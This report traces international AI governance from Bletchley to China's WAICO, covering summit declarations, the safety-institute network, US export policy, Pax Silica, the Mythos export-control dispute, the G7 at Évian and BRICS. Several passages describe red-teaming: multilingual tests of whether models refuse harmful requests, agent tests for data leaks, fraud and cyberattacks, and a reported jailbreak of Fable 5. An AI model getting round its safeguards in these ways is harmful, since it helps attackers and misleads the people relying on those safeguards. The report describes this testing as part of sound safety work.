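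India seems to have settled the declaration's wording before it knew who would sign. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised text for EU officials, leaves the number of countries blank. On 21 February India announced 88 endorsements, which Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organizations. By 24 February Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), bringing the total to 89 countries.

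This time the United States, Britain and China all signed. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists them among the endorsing countries, along with Russia, which had not signed any of the earlier texts.

"Secure and trusted AI" is one of the declaration's seven pillars, which India called chakras. The others are wider access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, AI for science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient and resilient systems. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary. The American administration had objected to regulation in Paris, so it would have found voluntary principles and an emphasis on growth easier to accept, though these may not have been its reasons for signing.

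### From severe risks to access and growth

The table counts only countries. The European Union also supported the first four texts.

| Text | Countries | China | United States | Britain | What it contains on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warning of catastrophic harm; promise to identify shared risks and study them together |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes | Support for safety institutes and a network to connect them |
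| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | No | Yes | Yes | Two named kinds of severe risk; plan to propose thresholds before Paris |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | Yes | No | No | Praise for the earlier summits; further work on information integrity and transparency |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Secure and trusted AI" as one of seven voluntary pillars |

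Critics of the change can point to the risk thresholds. In Seoul, 27 governments said they would try to agree within about nine months on when a model becomes too dangerous. Most of them then signed a text in Paris that did not mention the idea. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers in Paris emphasized AI's benefits over its risks, and thought this cast doubt on the companies' Seoul commitments too. The companies' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, but a summit with other priorities was poorly suited to putting public pressure on those that had missed the deadline.

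Others thought the original purpose had been too narrow. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the shift away from the earlier summits' safety agenda but found Paris disappointing in other ways. Summits devoted to the dangers of models built in two countries would have offered little to governments that came mainly for access to AI. By widening the subject, France and India tripled the number of countries involved. The Indian government called the result a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good, in a release quoted in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

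Both sides have a point, but the Seoul Ministerial Statement makes it hard to believe that the summits had to drop safety commitments to win wider support. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and India all accepted its passages on biological weapons and deceptive models, along with its promise of help with capacity-building. The difficulty was with the two leading AI powers. China took part in the Seoul summit but signed neither text, and by the time of the Paris summit the new American administration had lost interest in safety as a summit topic. The support of 89 countries for the New Delhi Declaration shows that the summits are popular, but it is weaker evidence of agreement about frontier AI, because no country had to accept a limit, a test or a deadline to join.

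### The network of safety institutes

More of the technical work on safety now takes place in the network that the ten countries and the European Union proposed in Seoul. Several governments had set up safety institutes after Bletchley, and the British and American ones had already agreed in April 2024 to work together, according to HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance*. The institutes differed a good deal. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found in its 2024 study *The AI Safety Institute Network* that each government was largely free to decide its institute's purpose.

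The Seoul Statement of Intent lists optional ways for the institutes to work together. They could share information about what particular models can do and where they fail, monitor harms and incidents, and jointly write tests or assemble test data.

The institutes launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, lists founding members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Of these, only Kenya's leader had not signed the Seoul Declaration. Germany and Italy had signed it but had no institutes of their own among the founding members.

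#### The joint tests

For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a supplied text. The main lesson was that small differences in how an institute set up a test could change the model's score, so two governments could test the same model in good faith and disagree about it.

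A second exercise, which the network reported in 2025, covered two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The institutes gave them harmful requests in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi and Kiswahili, to see whether they would refuse. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes also used AI models to grade the answers and found that people still needed to check the grading. In a third exercise the same year, the institutes tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

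These exercises help institutes produce results that other governments can trust, but they fall short of the joint testing of new frontier models before release that British ministers had described at Bletchley. In the first two exercises the institutes used open-weight models, so they needed no company's permission and no government had to reveal anything secret.

#### New names and a new coordinator

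Within about ten months, the British institute, the American institute and the network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not work on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

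The network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the change as part of a trend. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the speed of AI development. All ten founding members, including the United States, were still in the network, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

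The new name fits the members' earlier work, since their joint exercises were mostly about how to measure. It also makes it easier for the current American government to belong to the network. Britain became Network Coordinator when the name changed. The members have since met in Seoul and published a document on good practice in testing, which the UK AI Security Institute introduces in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

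#### Why China is outside

The founders never published a reason for leaving China out, but the network's history explains most of the exclusion. Their Seoul statement describes a network "among key partners" and sets no conditions for joining. The network grew out of a text that China had not signed, written by governments that had already met without China at Bletchley to discuss testing. Those governments planned to share information about the weaknesses of particular models, most of them American, and in 2024 the United States was trying to slow China's progress in AI through its chip controls.

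China also faced a practical obstacle, because it had no single institute to send in November 2024. It presented a body for that purpose in Paris three months later, but the network has not admitted it. India, another large country, is not on UKTN's list of members either, though it supported every summit text from Bletchley to New Delhi except the leaders' one in Seoul. The network looks more like a small group that has hardly grown than an alliance designed to exclude China, although its members would probably find a Chinese application much harder to accept than an Indian one.

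### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, about 16 months after New Delhi. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the dates in July 2026 at the UN's dialogue on AI, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. Two Swiss priorities are to let everyone take part in AI, including developing countries, and to connect rule-makers more closely with scientists and with those who put AI to use. Rösti also wants governance that works in practice.

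In the same speech, Rösti spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet, and warned about arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. The coalition also demanded that companies, researchers and civil society have a real part in AI governance, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

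The Swiss government settled the broad outline of the 2027 Geneva AI summit on 12 August, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that the government has set aside nearly 6 million francs and chosen Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, to run the preparations.

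## 2025 to September 2026: the initiatives led by the United States

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and kept the United States in the network of safety institutes, but his officials' aims for international meetings differed from the Biden administration's. They wanted other countries to adopt American AI and to help keep its supply chains out of China's reach.

### The AI Action Plan and the rejection of global governance

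The third part of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, covers foreign policy. It calls for the United States to turn its lead in chips, data centers and models into "an enduring global alliance" while stopping its adversaries from "free-riding" on American investment. The first of its seven sections is about exporting American AI to allies, and the second is about countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The next three cover tighter export controls, which are government limits on supplying a product to foreigners, and similar protections by other countries. Only the last two, on evaluating the national security risks of frontier models and on biosecurity, address the dangers discussed at Bletchley, and both seem to describe domestic work for the US government.

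Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes a passage from the plan that supports "likeminded nations working together" on AI. But the passage says too many such efforts had called for "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or had been influenced by Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. According to Tech Policy Press, the plan recommends that the United States "vigorously advocate" in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies for approaches that promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

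In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN meeting that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). In another statement at the UN, the US government called attempts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive".

Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest explanation in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the delegates in New Delhi, and argued that governance had to be local because it should serve particular people's needs. He thought that fear had held back nuclear power for decades and could do the same to AI, and that a focus on "speculative risks" protected established companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the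 AI economy. He also warned that central control in the name of safety would make tyrannical use of AI more likely.

Kratsios prefers rules written for one sector or use at a time, and a country is well placed to write such rules for the AI that its own hospitals and banks use. These rules offer much less protection against an attacker abroad, as Taiwan found later that year. The worldwide forums of the time also had little of the centralized control he warned about, since the UN's dialogue could only discuss AI and the summit declarations were not binding. His appeal to national self-determination is surprisingly close to China's 2023 Initiative, but China wanted a larger role for the UN, whereas Kratsios cited the UN's dialogue as an example of "a general atmosphere of fear".

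Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was more open to international cooperation at an event on 1 June 2026. He called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov/FCW, but saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people). He said the administration was discussing this and had not yet decided what to do.

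### The program for exporting American AI

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, companies bundle the infrastructure, tools and models a country needs to run AI, which officials call the AI stack, into ready-to-use systems. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that the selected companies receive faster export license reviews and priority access to federal credit, and that American officials promote their products to foreign governments.

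In New Delhi, Kratsios added help for buyers of American AI systems. Several agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, had started programs to help developing countries pay for the systems. A new branch of the Peace Corps, the Tech Prosperity Corps, would send technical volunteers to help countries use them. A National Champions Initiative would let a country combine the American stack with products from its own companies. Diplomats at the UN would call much of this capacity-building, but the help is tied to buying American technology. Kratsios said of American companies, "They build it; it's yours," and presented the offer as a route to "real AI sovereignty."

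The title of Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) sums up the main criticism. A government worried about its independence can download an open-weight Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek and run it without a contract with any American provider. The Action Plan responded to this alternative by encouraging leading open models from the United States as well. However, the models that foreign governments most wanted in 2026 were closed and available only through American companies.

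### Pax Silica

The export program promotes finished systems, while Pax Silica deals with the materials and industries needed to make them. The State Department coordinates this US-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, such as the rare earths used in electronics. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

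The declaration's signatories promise to work together, but it is not binding and does not require any member to buy, sell or block anything. According to Evertiq (2026), it aims to reduce "coercive dependencies", fix weak points in AI supply chains and protect sensitive technologies, and it calls for coordinated investment in infrastructure. A coercive dependency is one that a supplier can exploit, for example by withholding minerals during a dispute. China is the supplier most members have in mind.

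Seven more governments had joined before the State Department held a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Ten more joined at the summit, according to Tanner and colleagues: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24, counting the European Union as one member, and ITIF counted 25 by August. Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement. India is a member although it also belongs to BRICS. Canada and Mexico, which border the United States, have not joined.

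The partnership has its own Pax Fund, with money the administration took from an international technology fund under the CHIPS Act, a law to support chipmaking. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. By comparison, Kratsios said in February that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

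The fund's first use is a shipping platform that will begin as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities. Exporters of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals would get digital credentials showing where their goods came from, and approved cargo would clear customs faster. If the pilot works, other members will join. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) calls the project Pax Pass.

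#### The separate statement on AI opportunity

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and want to make it easier for private investors to fund companies across borders. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack".

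The text does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The signatories want AI to be "secure and trusted" but do not mention testing models, reporting incidents or preventing misuse. Helberg told the summit that governments should look at AI mainly "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction.

Pax Silica addresses some risks, chiefly technology theft and dependence on a hostile supplier. These are risks to the industry, whereas the Bletchley signatories worried about harm from the industry's models. Helberg came closest to that subject when he told the summit that the administration viewed danger "in a practical way", as threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity, and had released advanced models carefully so that friendly countries did not come under attack. None of the partnership's published work puts this approach into practice among its members.

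In November 2026, the United States and eight partners reached a narrower agreement that also concentrated on China. They committed to identifying and protecting AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving the country, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which cites the Financial Times.

### The order that cut off Anthropic's models

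The administration's careful approach to releases had already caused trouble abroad. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave only a small group of companies and agencies access to its Mythos model, because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and could help attackers break into systems as well as help defenders repair them. In June the company had two newer models, Mythos 5 for approved users and Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, for the public.

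On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placing both models under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, but the company had not agreed.

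Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration, which revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Because the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

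The administration then eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The administration lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, proposed a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. MeriTalk reported that the company had also strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse.

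The order affected allied governments as well as ordinary customers. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the Union lost it days later. Safety institutes in other countries faced the same restriction. The order was meant to prevent misuse of Fable 5, but it barred Britain's institute, which had helped test the model's safeguards before the launch and was one of the few public bodies that had examined it.

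### The G7 summit at Évian

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still offline. On the last day they had lunch with about a dozen technology executives, including Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with private companies only once before, at Deauville in 2011, according to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026). Kirton thought the leaders wanted this session because Mythos had exposed how weak their computer defenses were and the American government had then cut off access to it.

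The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* describes the lunch based on what anonymous sources familiar with it told CNBC. Amodei and Hassabis proposed that the United States lead a coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Amodei wanted the members to arrange access to frontier models among themselves, exclude China from their trade in chips and critical components, and work together against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Altman called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide expert analysis of risks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, but nobody made a binding commitment.

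The leaders also discussed a way around the June order. Lutnick suggested giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest American models, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reported that the partners could be countries or companies, and that they would use the models to strengthen their cyber defenses. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models. CEPA warned that access could become a privilege for Washington to grant, which may explain why the same European officials were also trying to build alternatives.

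President Emmanuel Macron described a more equal arrangement in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026). He said the governments had agreed to build a platform where democracies would set common standards and share information about security threats. He wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes but thought the answer could not be "a lack of cooperation between democracies". Ministers were to finish the plan in September.

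#### What the leaders put in writing

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements at Évian. None was devoted to governing frontier AI, though the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on it. There, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks, and the G7's cyber experts to share more information. Another statement dealt with protecting children online. Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) also quotes an agreement on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models.

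The leaders' texts do not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's own code of conduct for developers, although ministers had updated its reporting system only the month before. When Macron recalled the G7's earlier work on AI, he credited the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence instead. Nobody has explained the omission. One possible reason is the American Action Plan's dismissive language about "codes of conduct", and another is the pressing question of who could use Mythos.

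France did not invite China to the summit, though it had included China in a video conference with the G7 on 11 June about imbalances in the world economy. The leaders were therefore willing to discuss trade and growth with Beijing, but Macron and Amodei both wanted AI arrangements that would exclude it. On the last day of the summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join the AI organization China was setting up (The Next Web, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, 2026). Bitter thought excluding China left the G7's claim to universal legitimacy unsettled.

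Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) judged that France had achieved as much as could be expected, but far less than the world needed. That seems fair for AI too, since the leaders agreed to keep working on common standards and left decisions about access to the models to Washington.

### What allies concluded about American technology

Two days after the order, Carney told reporters, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for reducing dependence on foreign technology, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argued that Washington had shown it could withdraw a model at any time without having to give its reasons.

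Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, compared the order with the Snowden leaks of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. He thought the order treated allies as adversaries, as the United States had done then. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed American surveillance of foreign internet traffic. President Obama reassured Americans that the program did not apply to them, which alarmed people elsewhere and sent European customers looking for other suppliers. The distrust lasted for years, and Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements on transferring data to the United States.

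Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind the export program was "no longer relevant" to decision-makers. Others were less alarmed. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy thought the order could be a one-off. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expected some users to keep open Chinese models as a backup, but said no country was close enough to the United States in chips or data centers to worry the administration. The White House said it was balancing innovation against national security concerns that also affected its allies, and a State Department representative told The National that technology dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

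The order probably strengthened an existing movement. The European Union had launched its program for technological independence before 12 June, and Kerry's count of 135 publicly funded national AI projects in 46 countries must include many that predate the order. Governments also did not turn away from Washington at once. They can want an alternative to American AI and still want early access to it. On 25 June, with both models still shut off, 34 countries joined the United States in its statement on AI opportunity. The European Union joined Pax Silica at the same summit, although it had lost access to Mythos two weeks earlier.

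### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six American technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to safety commitments at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they accepted internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards, and that the administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

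The accord affects other countries because they use the same companies' models. A good audit in California would protect a hospital in Nairobi at no cost to Kenya. But only companies signed the accord, so a foreign government would still have to ask the developer or Washington what an auditor had found. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were also voluntary, but governments helped to set them up and three Chinese companies joined. Trump announced the new accord while rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

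### Whether a partnership protects safety better than a universal forum

The administration's policy implies that a partnership among the countries that make advanced AI can do more for safety than a forum open to everyone. No official set out the whole argument, but its parts appear in the Action Plan and in what Amodei and Kirton said around the time of the Évian summit.

The partners control most of the chips, the equipment and the leading models, so they, unlike the UN, can decide who gets them. A small group of allies can also share test results that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Kirton added that the United States could not protect its own networks without help from trusted governments, which gives even an "America First" administration a reason to cooperate. A universal forum needs the consent of governments that distrust one another, and the 89 countries behind the New Delhi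 Declaration could agree only on voluntary principles. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics find the partnership unfocused and too centered on the United States, but considers it well placed for the work.

In July, Chatham House argued for a minimum of global governance. It said countries share the dangers to health, nuclear security and banking, so they need some common arrangements for monitoring AI, exchanging information and contacting one another in an emergency. Restrictions on foreign access weaken these arrangements because they keep allied safety institutes from gathering evidence. Chatham House conceded that none of this could work without the United States and its companies.

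The value of a partnership depends on how long the partners' technical lead lasts and what they do with it. Hassabis estimated in January 2026 that China was about six months behind. If a Chinese developer catches up and publishes a model as capable as Mythos, no agreement among the G7 will keep it from criminals. The best argument for a partnership is that hospitals, banks and governments could use the delay to repair their systems. For that, the partners would have to give defenders in other countries early access to the most capable models, which the June order stopped them from doing. The "trusted partners" scheme would help if its members could rely on keeping their access. Neither Pax Silica nor the statement on AI opportunity covers early access.

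The administration has also been willing to lead a forum that includes China when the subject is growth. On 2 September 2026, while the United States chaired the G20, the group's innovation ministers issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies that covered pro-innovation policy and worker training. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article, called the statement the beginnings of an answer to China's new organization in Shanghai, although China's representatives had joined the consensus.

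## 2023 to October 2026: BRICS and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

While the United States was recruiting partners for its chips and models, China was working mainly with developing countries, first through BRICS, where it has to share control of the agenda with India and others, and then through the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

BRICS began as a group of large emerging economies, Brazil, Russia, India and China, which held their first summit in 2009. South Africa joined soon afterward. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates became members in 2024, and Indonesia in 2025. BRICS also counts Saudi Arabia as a member, for a total of eleven, though Saudi Arabia long left its own position unclear. Ten partner countries take part in some meetings without full membership. The leaders' declaration from Rio de Janeiro (BRICS, 2025) lists them as Belarus,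 Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam.

BRICS has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. A different member chairs it each year, hosts the summit and drafts most of the texts. The others must accept these by consensus, so a single government can block a statement. In May 2026 the foreign ministers met for two days in New Delhi but could not agree on a joint statement because the war in Iran had divided them. The meeting ended with only a chair's statement and outcome document (Backer, 2026, *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting*).

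BRICS members have found it easier to agree on AI than on war, because nearly all of them buy more AI than they sell and none opposes cheaper access to it.

### The Rio statement of July 2025

At the BRICS summit in Johannesburg in August 2023, Xi Jinping announced that the members had agreed to launch an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks. He wanted the group to exchange information, guard against risks and work toward widely supported governance standards. Two months later, he presented the Global AI Governance Initiative on behalf of China alone.

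Two years later, under Brazil's chairmanship, the leaders adopted their first separate text on AI, the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, in Rio on 6 July 2025. According to Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, it was the first of three single-subject documents planned for the summit. The others dealt with climate finance and with diseases linked to poverty.

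The leaders wanted the United Nations at the center of AI governance. They also warned that a proliferation of governance initiatives could worsen inequalities between countries, though China proposed another organization less than three weeks later. They upheld each country's right to regulate AI within its borders and supported open-source development and the worldwide sharing of technology and knowledge. According to D'Auria's summary of the text for the Brazilian chair's website, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, access should be fair and inclusive whatever a country's level of economic development.

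The leaders called in general terms for AI governance that would address risks and build trust, but they proposed nothing like the thresholds for dangerous capabilities that 27 governments had discussed in Seoul the year before.

Five months before the Rio summit, Brazil, India and China had joined France, Germany and Japan in Paris in endorsing a text that also supported open models, help for developing countries and a role for the UN. The Rio leaders put more weight on sovereignty, but the two groups wanted much the same things on access to AI. CADE's *BRICS Leaders Agree on Joint Approach to Technology, Finance, and Global Challenges* is therefore only partly right to present the Rio approach as an alternative vision for digital governance.

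### Where the members differ

Each of the four largest members brought its own concerns. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil was preoccupied with the power of technology companies, and told the summit that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". Brazil's supreme court had blocked the social network X for more than a month in 2024. The Rio leaders also asked for protection against AI developers using data without authorization, and for fair payment to the people whose work they use. These protections matter more to a country with a large music and television industry than to one trying to train competitive models quickly.

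Russia wants partners because sanctions have cut it off from Western chips and software. In December 2024 President Vladimir Putin announced an AI Alliance Network to connect national AI associations from BRICS and other countries. Russia had argued at UNESCO that each state should regulate AI as it saw fit, so the passages on sovereignty would have suited Russia.

China is the only BRICS member whose companies build models close to the frontier. It benefits when BRICS endorses open-source sharing, because Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models. It also benefits when the group objects to restrictions on technology, because China is the main target of those restrictions.

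India has the most reason to be wary of China. After a deadly border clash with China in 2020, it banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps. It helped found the Global Partnership on AI, which China never joined, and it now belongs to Pax Silica. India accepts BRICS texts on access and development but has shown no wish to let China lead the group's work on AI.

India chaired BRICS in 2026. The BRICS foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint text in May. The outcome document from their meeting covered AI, cybersecurity and connectivity, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The ministers saw AI as an opportunity for growth and sustainable development and wanted more international cooperation to make AI resources accessible. The leaders did agree on a joint text, the New Delhi Declaration, which they adopted on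 12 September. It is separate from the declaration of the same name from India's AI summit in February.

### What BRICS has produced besides texts

BRICS has done little practical work on AI, and much of that work is China's. By October 2024 China had set up a China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025), published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, includes a photograph of the center's logo on display in Shanghai. The center is a Chinese institution that offers cooperation to the other members, not one that all eleven own. Putin's network is likewise a Russian project.

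At Rio, Lula also announced a study of whether undersea cables could connect the members directly. Such cables would help move data between them, but the project was only at the study stage. The New Development Bank, which the five original members founded, can lend for digital infrastructure, though it is a general development bank, not an AI fund.

The members' national science academies have also met, and in 2026 they issued a joint statement on using AI for problems such as climate change, public health and food security. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) complained, as the leaders had in Rio, that a few countries and firms held most of the world's AI capability.

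BRICS has no equivalent of the exercises in which safety institutes from several countries tested the same model and compared results. One reason is that BRICS has no secretariat, so a project depends on the enthusiasm of whichever country has the chair, and the next chair may have other interests. Another is that shared standards would probably be Chinese, since no other member has comparable technology, and India would be unlikely to accept them. A treaty organization with its own staff and no Indian veto would avoid both problems.

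### Li Qiang's proposal and the 2025 action plan

Premier Li Qiang, who had represented China in Rio in Xi's absence, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 and proposed a world AI cooperation organization. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presents the proposal as a way to make AI development and governance more open, inclusive and equitable. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and mentioned chip shortages and barriers to talent exchange. Three days earlier the White House had published its AI Action Plan, with its call for an American-led alliance.

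China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) on the day of Li's speech. Its 13 points include building digital infrastructure, supplying good training data, managing AI's energy use and helping developing countries build capacity. The point on safety is more concrete than anything in the Rio statement. China proposed a system for testing and evaluating risks, different rules for different levels of risk, and arrangements for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. China also called for more research on making models interpretable, so that people can understand how they reach their outputs.

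Xi promoted the new organization at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November. By the following June, officials were telling journalists that preparations had accelerated and that all countries were welcome, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The process took less than a year from proposal to signing. The Council of Europe's AI convention took considerably longer, but it obliges states to protect people's rights, whereas the Shanghai agreement mainly sets up an institution.

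### The signing in Shanghai

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Several other countries sent senior figures, including deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xi spoke the next day at the opening of that year's World AI Conference. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many of the governments represented there had therefore not signed the agreement.

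Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, mostly through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The table follows the list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China.

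| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (SESEC counts Russia here) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
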